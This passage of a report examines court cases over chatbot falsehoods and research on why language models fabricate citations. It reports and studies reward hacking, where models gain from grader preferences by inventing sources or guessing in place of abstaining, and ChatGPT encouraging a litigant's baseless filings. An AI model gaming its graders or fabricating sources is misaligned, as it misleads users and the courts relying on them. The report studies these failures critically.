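Lawyers who commented on the ruling differed over its importance. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called it a milestone but described its effect on the law as incremental, because the law already dealt with liability for pre-programmed automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told a mailing list of legal academics that it was "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases. Other judges may still find the reasoning persuasive, since it applies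 an ordinary rule about careless statements rather than a new theory of AI.

### Was the answer a hallucination?

The decision does not establish that the chatbot fabricated the refund policy, although Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* says it did. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the chatbot's nature, and he defined a chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a person's prompts and input. That definition covers both language models and programs that match keywords to answers staff wrote in advance.

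The chatbot could plausibly have been a simpler program than a language model. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer service bots still worked from scripts. The answer also looks as though someone could have written it beforehand, because it has emphasised text, a link to the policy page and the title of the refund form. But companies already had access to language models, and a model can also produce a linked and formatted answer.

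The decision leaves open where the chatbot's wrong answer came from, so Moffatt is not a confirmed case of hallucination. The chatbot may have repeated a script written by an employee who misread the policy. Rivers's reasoning would still apply in that case, because he held the airline responsible for its website without asking how the text got there. The ruling therefore helps show who is responsible for an automated statement, but it provides no evidence of how often language models invent things.

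### How the case differs from a fabricated citation

Moffatt and Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief in Mata, both believed false statements by a chatbot. Schwartz's mistake took up the other side's time, and he had to pay a penalty. Moffatt's mistake was at Moffatt's own expense until the tribunal ordered Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, to pay compensation. The tribunal did not say whether another company supplied the chatbot, and it ordered nobody else to pay.

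Evidence of a chatbot's false statement is also easier to lose than a false citation, which stays in the court file. A customer's conversation with a chatbot may vanish when the browser closes. Moffatt had a screenshot, but without it would have had to persuade the tribunal that the chatbot had contradicted the airline's written policy, possibly with no access to any logs the airline had kept.

Moffatt's case fits the pattern of delayed detection. The refused refund exposed the error, the screenshot showed where it came from, and the tribunal decided who had to pay. But recovering a few hundred dollars took 15 months and a persistent customer. Many people in the same position would give up, and anyone who read the chatbot's answer but never applied for a refund would not discover that it was wrong.

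Air Canada said it had noted the problem for an update a year before it lost the case. If it made the change, it was responding to a customer's complaint, not to the ruling. The threat of liability may still have given the airline a reason to take such complaints seriously.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Claims against companies that develop language models have mostly concerned defamation, a false statement of fact about someone, made to another person, that harms the subject's reputation. In the United States, plaintiffs must also prove fault. Private individuals must usually show at least negligence, while public figures must show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

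In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun news site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington state. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first said it could not open the link he had given it, and it produced false information only after more questions. It claimed that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. In *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters says that ChatGPT made him the defendant in a nonexistent case called Gottlieb v. Walters.

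Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI on 5 June 2023. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* treats as independent.

The court first held that the output was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reasons: ChatGPT had repeatedly warned Riehl about errors, he knew from experience that it could give "flat-out fictional responses", and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he had not believed the output.

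The court also found that Walters had proved neither negligence nor actual malice. Fault is harder to prove in a case like this than in Moffatt's. Air Canada had to keep its chatbot consistent with its own written policy, and it could have tested for that directly. OpenAI cannot check every statement ChatGPT might generate about every person, so one false statement is weak evidence that it took less care than a reasonable developer would.

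Finally, Walters had not shown any harm. The only person known to have read the accusation did not believe it and found the error himself before it could spread.

Riehl was an experienced user who checked the output, which limits what the case establishes about disclaimers. A court could still reach a different result if a reader had believed the output and refused to hire the person it described. Disclaimers and terms of service can defeat that person's claim by affecting how a reasonable user would understand the answer, even though the person has usually not seen the disclaimer or agreed to the terms.

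AEI, an American think tank, notes in its analysis of the case that OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate the output for accuracy. It argues that the ruling gives developers a reason to be open about their products' faults. But a general warning takes a developer almost no effort to add, and it does not identify which sentence is false or lower the error rate. If a warning were enough to avoid liability in most cases, developers would have little further reason to reduce hallucinations.

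Walters apparently did not appeal. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes, found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026.

### Starbuck's claims against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had more success than Walters. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August for an undisclosed sum and took him on as an adviser on political bias and hallucinations, 蕃新聞 reports. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Meta was at fault.

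In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over statements by its AI models, including false accusations of sexual assault. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling only allows the case to continue, and Starbuck still has to prove his claims.

*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving actual malice, which relies on chatbot output that allegedly incriminates the chatbot's developer. Courts have good reason to be wary of such evidence. A model's account of what its developer knew could be a hallucination, like ChatGPT's false assurance to Schwartz that the Varghese case was real. Internal emails or error reports would be much better proof.

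### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has better evidence of harm than Walters. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers explained they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company.

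The company and four of its officers sued Google in state court in March 2025. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that the suit concerns autocomplete, which suggests search terms, and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with search results.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that Google cited numerous sources for the accusation, none of which contained it. If this is true, the overview misrepresented its sources, and a customer would have had to read them to notice.

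Wolf River says some customers believed the accusation. One contacted the company on 5 March 2025 about what Google had displayed, and cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive said the accusation was false. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real financial losses.

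Wolf River still has to prove fault and causation. In its complaint, the company identified lost business worth many hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in an accompanying letter it claimed $24.7 million in losses for 2024 alone. By June 2025 it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. To recover such sums, it would need to show how many people stayed away because of the overview rather than the price or a competitor's offer. People who read the overview and never contacted the company are the hardest to count.

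So far the courts have decided only where to hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court in June 2025, but a defendant must do so within 30 days of learning that the claim qualifies. On 9 January 2026, a federal judge held that the letter had started that period in March, and he sent the case back to state court. 蕃新聞 found no report of a ruling on the defamation claim itself by 15 November 2026.

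### German orders against Google

German courts have acted faster because the claimants asked for an order to stop the false statements. Claimants can get such an order without proving negligence or calculating lost business, the two issues likely to take up most of Wolf River's case.

In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop showing AI Overviews that falsely tied two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. Search engines have some legal protection because they point to other people's websites, as Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* explains. The court held that this protection did not apply because the overviews combine material into new statements by Google itself.

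Google replied that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Air Canada made the same argument about its linked page, and the Munich court rejected it too. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* cites research suggesting that about 1% of users click on a source link after reading an overview. It also cites an analysis in which the linked source did not support 56% of the correct answers, so even a careful user could not always confirm an answer from its links.

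The Regional Court of Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search, had said a local doctor who had recently left his post was the subject of criminal proceedings. The proceedings were real but involved another former professor. The doctor had sent Google a detailed explanation in August, but Google said it would not act. The court banned three versions of the answer, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

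Unlike sanctions on lawyers, these orders put legal pressure directly on the developer. But they require Google only to stop making particular statements about one doctor or two publishers. It could comply by blocking those answers without making its model more accurate about other people.

The law in Germany is also unsettled. The Aachen court acted in an emergency without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge the order. Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling but then reportedly settled. In June, a Berlin court hearing a trademark dispute treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results rather than as Google's own statements. The overview in that case had accurately repeated information from other websites, which may explain the different outcome.

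### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life's American subsidiary is trying to make a developer pay the cost of AI-written court papers. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up any future claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he said the settlement prevented it.

National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives the insurer's account of what happened next. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. A federal judge in Illinois denied the motion in February 2025. By then she had started another lawsuit, and she later added Nippon Life to it. The insurer attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT, including one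 that cites an invented case, Carr v. Gateway, Inc.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. The insurer seeks $10.3 million and an order to stop ChatGPT from providing legal services, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026).

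In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool". OpenAI also argued that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at people who misuse the tool, and that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it also praises ChatGPT for helping people without lawyers. The two positions are compatible, since a product can be helpful without having intent, as a book of legal forms is. But Nippon Life argues that the relevant intent is that of OpenAI, the defendant. It points to how OpenAI trained the model and alleges that the company knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations.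 Proof of that knowledge would be important, but automated monitoring does not necessarily mean that any employee understood what Dela Torre was doing.

Causation is also difficult, because Nippon Life has to show that OpenAI should pay for Dela Torre's choices. She decided to ignore her lawyer and file each paper, and the judge in her own cases could have penalised her or restricted further filings.

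The licensing claim has a different weakness. Illinois has a 1917 law that specifically bans corporations from practising law, but Kalish notes that Nippon Life sued under an older statute on unlicensed individuals. The judge will have to decide whether that statute covers a company whose software drafts legal papers. The motion to dismiss was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026.

Even a complete victory for Nippon Life would do little to clarify liability for hallucinations. The company mainly complains that ChatGPT encouraged and wrote many hopeless filings, which would have cost it nearly as much to answer if every citation had been real. A developer that wanted to avoid such claims might restrict legal drafting altogether, which would also affect people with good cases who cannot afford a lawyer.

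### Product liability

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, so claimants may not have to prove fault. In the United States, developers dispute that these rules apply to them. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October, in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product.

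The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. Its rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances it must presume a defect or a causal link that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove.

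The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any of these harms, does not by itself give rise to liability.

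Moffatt's loss was purely economic. The chatbot's answer caused no injury and damaged no property or data, so a European customer in the same position could not recover the difference in fares under the directive. That customer would have to rely on national law, such as contract, consumer protection or negligence law. Claims by Wolf River and Nippon Life would fail for another reason too, because both are companies and only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive.

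The directive more closely fits cases where a false answer leads to physical injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The directive would cover such an injury, but the claimant would still have to prove that the software was defective.

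The preamble also says that information is not a product, which could give developers a defence. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in VI v Krone (2021) that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed bad health advice. A column in the paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's false medical answer is the same sort of information. The counterargument is that a newspaper is a physical object that carries someone's advice, whereas the software itself generates the answer, so a false answer can be a sign that the software is defective.

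## Why language models invent sources, and whether the penalties have changed them

Product liability depends on whether software is defective, but a language model can invent a source without any mistake in its programming. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces such errors to how developers ordinarily train and test models. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

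One of their examples closely resembles a fabricated citation. They asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he wrote at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. The correct title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". ChatGPT named the right university but gave the year as 2002 and the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007, each under a different false title.

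### Facts that appear only once

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every training document were accurate. A model can spell correctly in sentences it has never encountered because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays and case citations do not. For example, Gibbs v. Maxwell House is at page 1153 of volume 738 of the Federal Reporter's second series, which can't be worked out from the case's name. A model can give that reference reliably only if its training text contained it.

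Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, then uses the model as a judge by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections,

share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

If a birthday is missing from the training text, the judge can only guess, and it misjudges about half the statements. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100%, which is consistent with the 364 in 365 chance that a guessed date is wrong.

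"Why Language Models Hallucinate" adapts a method of the mathematician Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model will lack. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, the sample probably missed many others. For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear just once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because many documents mention it, whereas an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary.

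A famous Supreme Court decision, like Einstein's birthday, appears many times in training data, while a trial court's ruling on a narrow point may appear once or not at all. Under the theory, models should therefore fabricate more on questions with few real cases. Schwartz asked ChatGPT about such a question in Mata, and Jae Lee turned to ChatGPT in Park v. Kim because she had trouble finding a relevant case. Lawyers may be most tempted to ask a chatbot for a case when they can't find one themselves, and on those questions it is least likely to supply a real one.

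The proof applies to base models whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in their training text, but a finished product can avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies that it does not know. It would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use to a lawyer. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

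### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say that it does not know or that no source fits, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model with even a slight chance of being right gains by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, may still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer containing some hallucinations.

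They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting points for errors. A right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p exceeds t, so answering beats abstaining only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

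The table applies the rule to a model that is 20% sure of a case citation and to one that is 95% sure.

| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that is 20% sure of a citation scores better on average by supplying it, even though it will be false four times out of five. With any of the three penalties, the model scores better by abstaining. A model that is 95% sure should answer under all of these grading schemes.

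The best threshold for legal research is unclear. A penalty of 9 would suit a lawyer who thinks one false citation is as harmful as nine correct ones are useful. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. Kalai and colleagues would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it, because a model can then adjust its caution to match.

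They want the rule added to established benchmarks. They think a separate hallucination test would do less, because a model that declined to answer would still lose points on all the other tests. Connecting a model to a search engine does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

The mathematics shows that guessing raises a score under these rules, but not how much benchmarks contribute to hallucination in finished products. That depends on how heavily developers train their models to do well on benchmarks. Developers also choose the rewards used in post-training, and can penalise false citations there however public benchmarks are scored.

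### What happens when users ask for citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) directly examined the effect of post-training. The study was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and analysis methods were on record before any model answered a question. Its 900 questions are divided equally among American federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concern well-known works, a third concern real but rarely cited works, and a third have no real source, so any citation a model offers for them is false.

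Naboulsi put these questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. All came from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three were base models and nine had some post-training. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including one base model.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One included no extra instruction, another requested at least two citations, a third included a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and the last requested a long answer but did not mention sources. Software then looked up the citations in bibliographic databases, and a language model with web search rechecked those that the databases could not confirm. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

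| Checkpoints | No extra instruction | Asked for citations | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Asking for citations therefore raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models, or by 41.5 points more when all fifteen checkpoints are included. For legal questions alone, the differences were 42.5 and 40.5 points. The checking procedure had accepted any citation that the databases seemed to confirm, but only 12 of 20 such confirmations in a hand-checked sample were right, so these figures include a correction. Without it, the overall differences are 33.5 and 28.9 points.

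Answer length does not explain the result, although longer answers have more room for citations. In the original twelve checkpoints, post-trained models fabricated sources in about 45% of answers when the prompt asked for a long answer, compared with 74% when it asked for sources. Part of the increase comes from the number of citations, since an answer with three has more chances to include a false one than an answer with one.

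Base models often cite nothing even when asked for sources, so their low fabrication rates do not show that they cite accurately. The base version of OLMo-2 gave citations in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version. Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that Naboulsi added later, does cite sources, and it fabricated at least one in 71.7% of its answers when asked for them. Naboulsi does not know why it differs from the others.

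Across the original twelve checkpoints, adding a sentence to the prompt saying that uncertainty was preferable reduced the share of answers containing a citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. These figures do not show whether the missing citations would have been false.

### Reward hacking as an explanation

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to represent. A rater who prefers answers with sources but never looks them up would reward a fabricated citation as much as a real one. If developers trained a model on such ratings, it could learn to cite sources whether or not they exist.

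Some of Naboulsi's results fit this explanation. For questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage of post-training. With all fifteen checkpoints, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Naboulsi also built a simple automatic rater that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether author and journal names looked plausible. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to about 52%, so the scores depended mostly on how many citations an answer had.

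But post-training raised fabrication about as much for well-known works as for rarely cited ones, contrary to Naboulsi's main prediction. Naboulsi had expected a larger increase for rarely cited works because a model is unlikely to have learned them, even though they exist. With the original twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With all fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

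The timing also fits the theory poorly. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Training on preferences or rewards comes later. A model that has learned to follow instructions may simply supply citations when asked, even when it cannot get them right. Naboulsi concedes that the study cannot separate obedience from reward hacking, because it compares existing models without changing the reward.

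In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, regardless of whether its answer was right. On 320 new questions, the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

Accuracy fell mainly because the model stopped giving a yes or no. The share of its answers that ended with one in the required format fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards. The reward favoured answers longer than the program's limit allowed, so the final line was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk therefore cannot tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing itself or had only reached the length limit.

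Their experiment shows that rewarding citations can produce more citations but less useful answers. They checked only the form of the citations, so the experiment does not show that the extra ones were false. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers in one test set passed that check, but the invented Varghese case would have passed it too. A sensible developer would include correctness in the reward, so the experiment is better evidence of what a bad reward can do than of what companies have done.

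Naboulsi's study has other limits. One person designed it and labelled all the citations used to check the automatic judge. When the judge flagged a citation as fabricated, it was right about 80% of the time, and it caught 78% of the fabrications in a hand-labelled sample. It also became stricter partway through the study. The models tested have 8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none is a closed commercial product such as ChatGPT. The large differences between prompts are more reliable than the exact rates.

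Another result suggests that developers could use a model's internal activity to help flag fabricated citations. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one small model, Tülu-3-8B, as it processed its own citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier would rate the fabricated one as more suspect about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. These results do not prove that the model represents fabricated citations as false.

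### Whether models improved after the first scandals

In the Princeton experiment, Liu and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025. Each had been the default for free users, so many self-represented litigants would have used them. The error rate fell sharply from the early GPT-3.5 models to a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but had risen again by GPT-5.1.

The last column below shows the chance that a document with ten citations has at least one that is false. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the true chance would be lower if they tend to cluster in the same documents.

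| Model | Citations wrong | Chance of at least one false citation in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% |
| Best GPT-4o version | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% |

Even the best of these models would have put a false citation in about one in eight such documents. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document, which gives the reader more to check and raises the chance of an error.

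Newer models also cite lesser-known cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o version. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases but had the lowest error rates, although the theory about rare facts would suggest that obscure cases make errors more likely. The obscurity of the cases therefore does not explain the differences between generations.

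The large improvement came after the Mata ruling of June 2023, but so did much general progress in language models, and nothing in the experiment links the improvement to the court's penalty. The rate then rose again while American courts were sanctioning far more lawyers and imposing larger fines. If court penalties strongly influenced OpenAI's training, a fall would be more likely. Still, GPT-5.1 might have been even worse without the bad publicity.

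Legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in the 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues. Demir compares these rates with an earlier study in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries. The gap suggests that access to a legal database helps. These figures count queries with a faulty answer, while the Princeton figures count false citations, so the two sets cannot be ranked together. The legal tools have probably changed since the evaluation, so its results are best treated as a record of how they performed then. They are still not safe to use unchecked. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

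### Models that should have abstained

Demir's multiple-choice test from October 2026 includes newer models and measures whether they guess or abstain. The right answer is sometimes "none of these". The table compares the two ways a language model can fail.

| Model | Picked a description when none was right | Chose "none" when a right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
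| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

All six models rarely abstain when an excerpt has a right answer, but five of them usually guess even when there is none. GPT-6 Luna does better than GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, which suggests some progress, though it still guessed in two-thirds of the excerpts without a right answer.

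These are mostly cheap, small models, and Demir allowed them little or no reasoning. A company's strongest model might do much better if given time to reason. But extra reasoning does not guarantee more caution. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which training models to reason made them, on average, 24% worse at abstaining.

Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Two of them show how the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues could change which model looks better. The table rescores Demir's results per 100 excerpts, with 1 point for a right description, 0 for "none", and either no penalty or a 3-point penalty for a wrong description.

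| Decision model | Right | Wrong | "None" | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 59.4 | 25.7 | 14.9 | 59.4 | −17.6 |
| Jev | 41.9 | 18.1 | 39.9 | 41.9 | −12.5 |

Without a penalty, pplx-decider easily outscores the more cautious Jev because it answers more often. Jev scores higher when the penalty is applied, but both then score below zero, which is what a program would get by always choosing "none". A benchmark's scoring rule can therefore determine which product gets advertised as the best.

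Caution can also make a model less useful. Jev chose "none" in 26.2% of the excerpts that had a right answer, and a lawyer would soon tire of a research tool that so often missed a case it had been given. Combining models worked better in Demir's test. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong description in 18.4% of excerpts. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider agreed reduced this to 9.4%, but a person would have had to review 12.7% of excerpts unnecessarily, up from 3.0%.

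### How a penalty on a user could reach a developer

A fine on a lawyer affects a developer only if someone passes on the cost or the developer changes its product to avoid further trouble. The most direct way is through lost customers, but this pressure is probably weak for a general chatbot. Every model in the Princeton experiment was free, so a self-represented litigant who stopped using one would not have cancelled a subscription. Customers also need to know which product failed, and Pfefferkorn could identify the tool in fewer than a third of American cases involving lawyers. Companies that sell legal research tools have more to lose because lawyers are their main customers.

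A large law firm might negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to guarantee that citations are real, or to repay the firm for any sanctions. That would give the vendor a financial reason to prevent fabrications. But OpenAI's standard terms put the risk on users by requiring them to check the output. Solo lawyers and people without lawyers, who account for most of the known American cases, have little power to negotiate different terms.

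Competition between vendors has had more visible effects. Some vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations, which suggests they thought customers cared. But the results from Magesh and colleagues show that this pressure is weak, since a vendor can make the claim when it is false and most buyers cannot test it.

Decision models are a more substantial response to the demand for reliable answers. TypeSafe trains its model Jev to give probabilities that match outcomes, and does not train it on human preferences. Jev appeared in September 2026, and by late that month an analysis had found 2,170 public software projects using it. But they used it mainly for scoring and judging within larger programs, so its popularity is not evidence that court sanctions changed what developers build.

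Lawsuits could penalize developers directly, but so far they have done little to make models more accurate. Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI, and the German orders against Google covered particular false statements, which the company could block without retraining its model.

The clearest way for courts to influence model development is through the tests used to evaluate models. Liu and colleagues and Demir both cite court sanctions as a reason for their work, and both published tests that any developer can run. Liu and colleagues modelled theirs on errors in real filings. If developers began competing on such tests, a lawyer's mistake in one case could help improve a model that thousands of others use. But neither study shows that a developer has trained a model to do better on them.

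Organisations can change how their benchmarks score models. Naboulsi notes that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, began giving zero to coding attempts that it identified as reward hacking. This removes the gain from cheating, but it would still be too mild under the rule from Kalai and colleagues, because an attempt that is caught scores no lower than abstaining. A model would still gain by trying whenever it had some chance of success.

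A better benchmark might also help legal experts more than people without lawyers. Lou and Shin point out that existing legal benchmarks use questions that legal experts have tidied up, with the relevant facts in a sensible order. Self-represented litigants tend to leave out important facts or bury them in a long story, and may start from a mistaken idea of the law. Lou and Shin cite a study in which models filled in missing details with assumptions 41.1% of the time. They also rewrote a sample of law exam questions to resemble what people without lawyers might ask, and all three models they tested did worse.

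A developer could therefore improve its scores on expert questions without giving self-represented litigants, who file most of the false citations, much better answers.

### Whether errors are becoming harder to detect

If courts punish invented cases most reliably, filers and developers have the strongest reason to remove those. More of the remaining errors would then be misrepresented authorities, which are harder to notice. In October 2026, 42% of the matters in Charlotin's database involved a misrepresented authority, which offers some support for this worry.

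But one total cannot show a change over time. Charlotin records seven misrepresented cases in Mata, so misrepresentation was present from the start. To find a trend, a researcher would have to compare the share of each type of error by filing date. Even that could mislead, because judges and opponents who have learned to distrust AI-written briefs may now read more of the cited cases and find errors that earlier readers missed.

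A rise in misrepresented cases as a share of all errors could have two causes. Suppose a group of filings contains 60 invented cases and 40 misrepresented ones, and better checking removes 45 of the invented cases. Misrepresentations would rise from 40% of the errors to 73%, although their number had not changed and courts were better off. The more worrying possibility is substitution, in which a model that can no longer invent a case cites the nearest real one and misdescribes it, so the number of misrepresented cases goes up.

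Demir's results make substitution plausible. When the right description was missing, the models often chose a similar one from another case, which is roughly what a research tool would do if it had to cite something but could cite only real cases. But the test does not compare models before and after a ban on invented cases, so it cannot show that one error replaces the other.

The studies of fabrication rates cannot settle the question either. Liu and colleagues counted only citations that did not exist or had the wrong name. Naboulsi planned to count real sources cited for claims they do not support, but the automated grader found none among tens of thousands of citations. It is more likely that the grader missed such errors than that the models never made them.

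Researchers could test this directly by giving one model the same drafting requests twice, once normally and once with software that rejects any citation it cannot find in a database. Lawyers who did not know which version had produced each document would then read the cited cases and count how often the document misrepresented them. If the number per document stayed the same, database checks would be a clear improvement. If it rose, developers would also need to reward models for describing a case correctly, or for saying that no case fits.

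## Which other AI failures could be exposed in the same way

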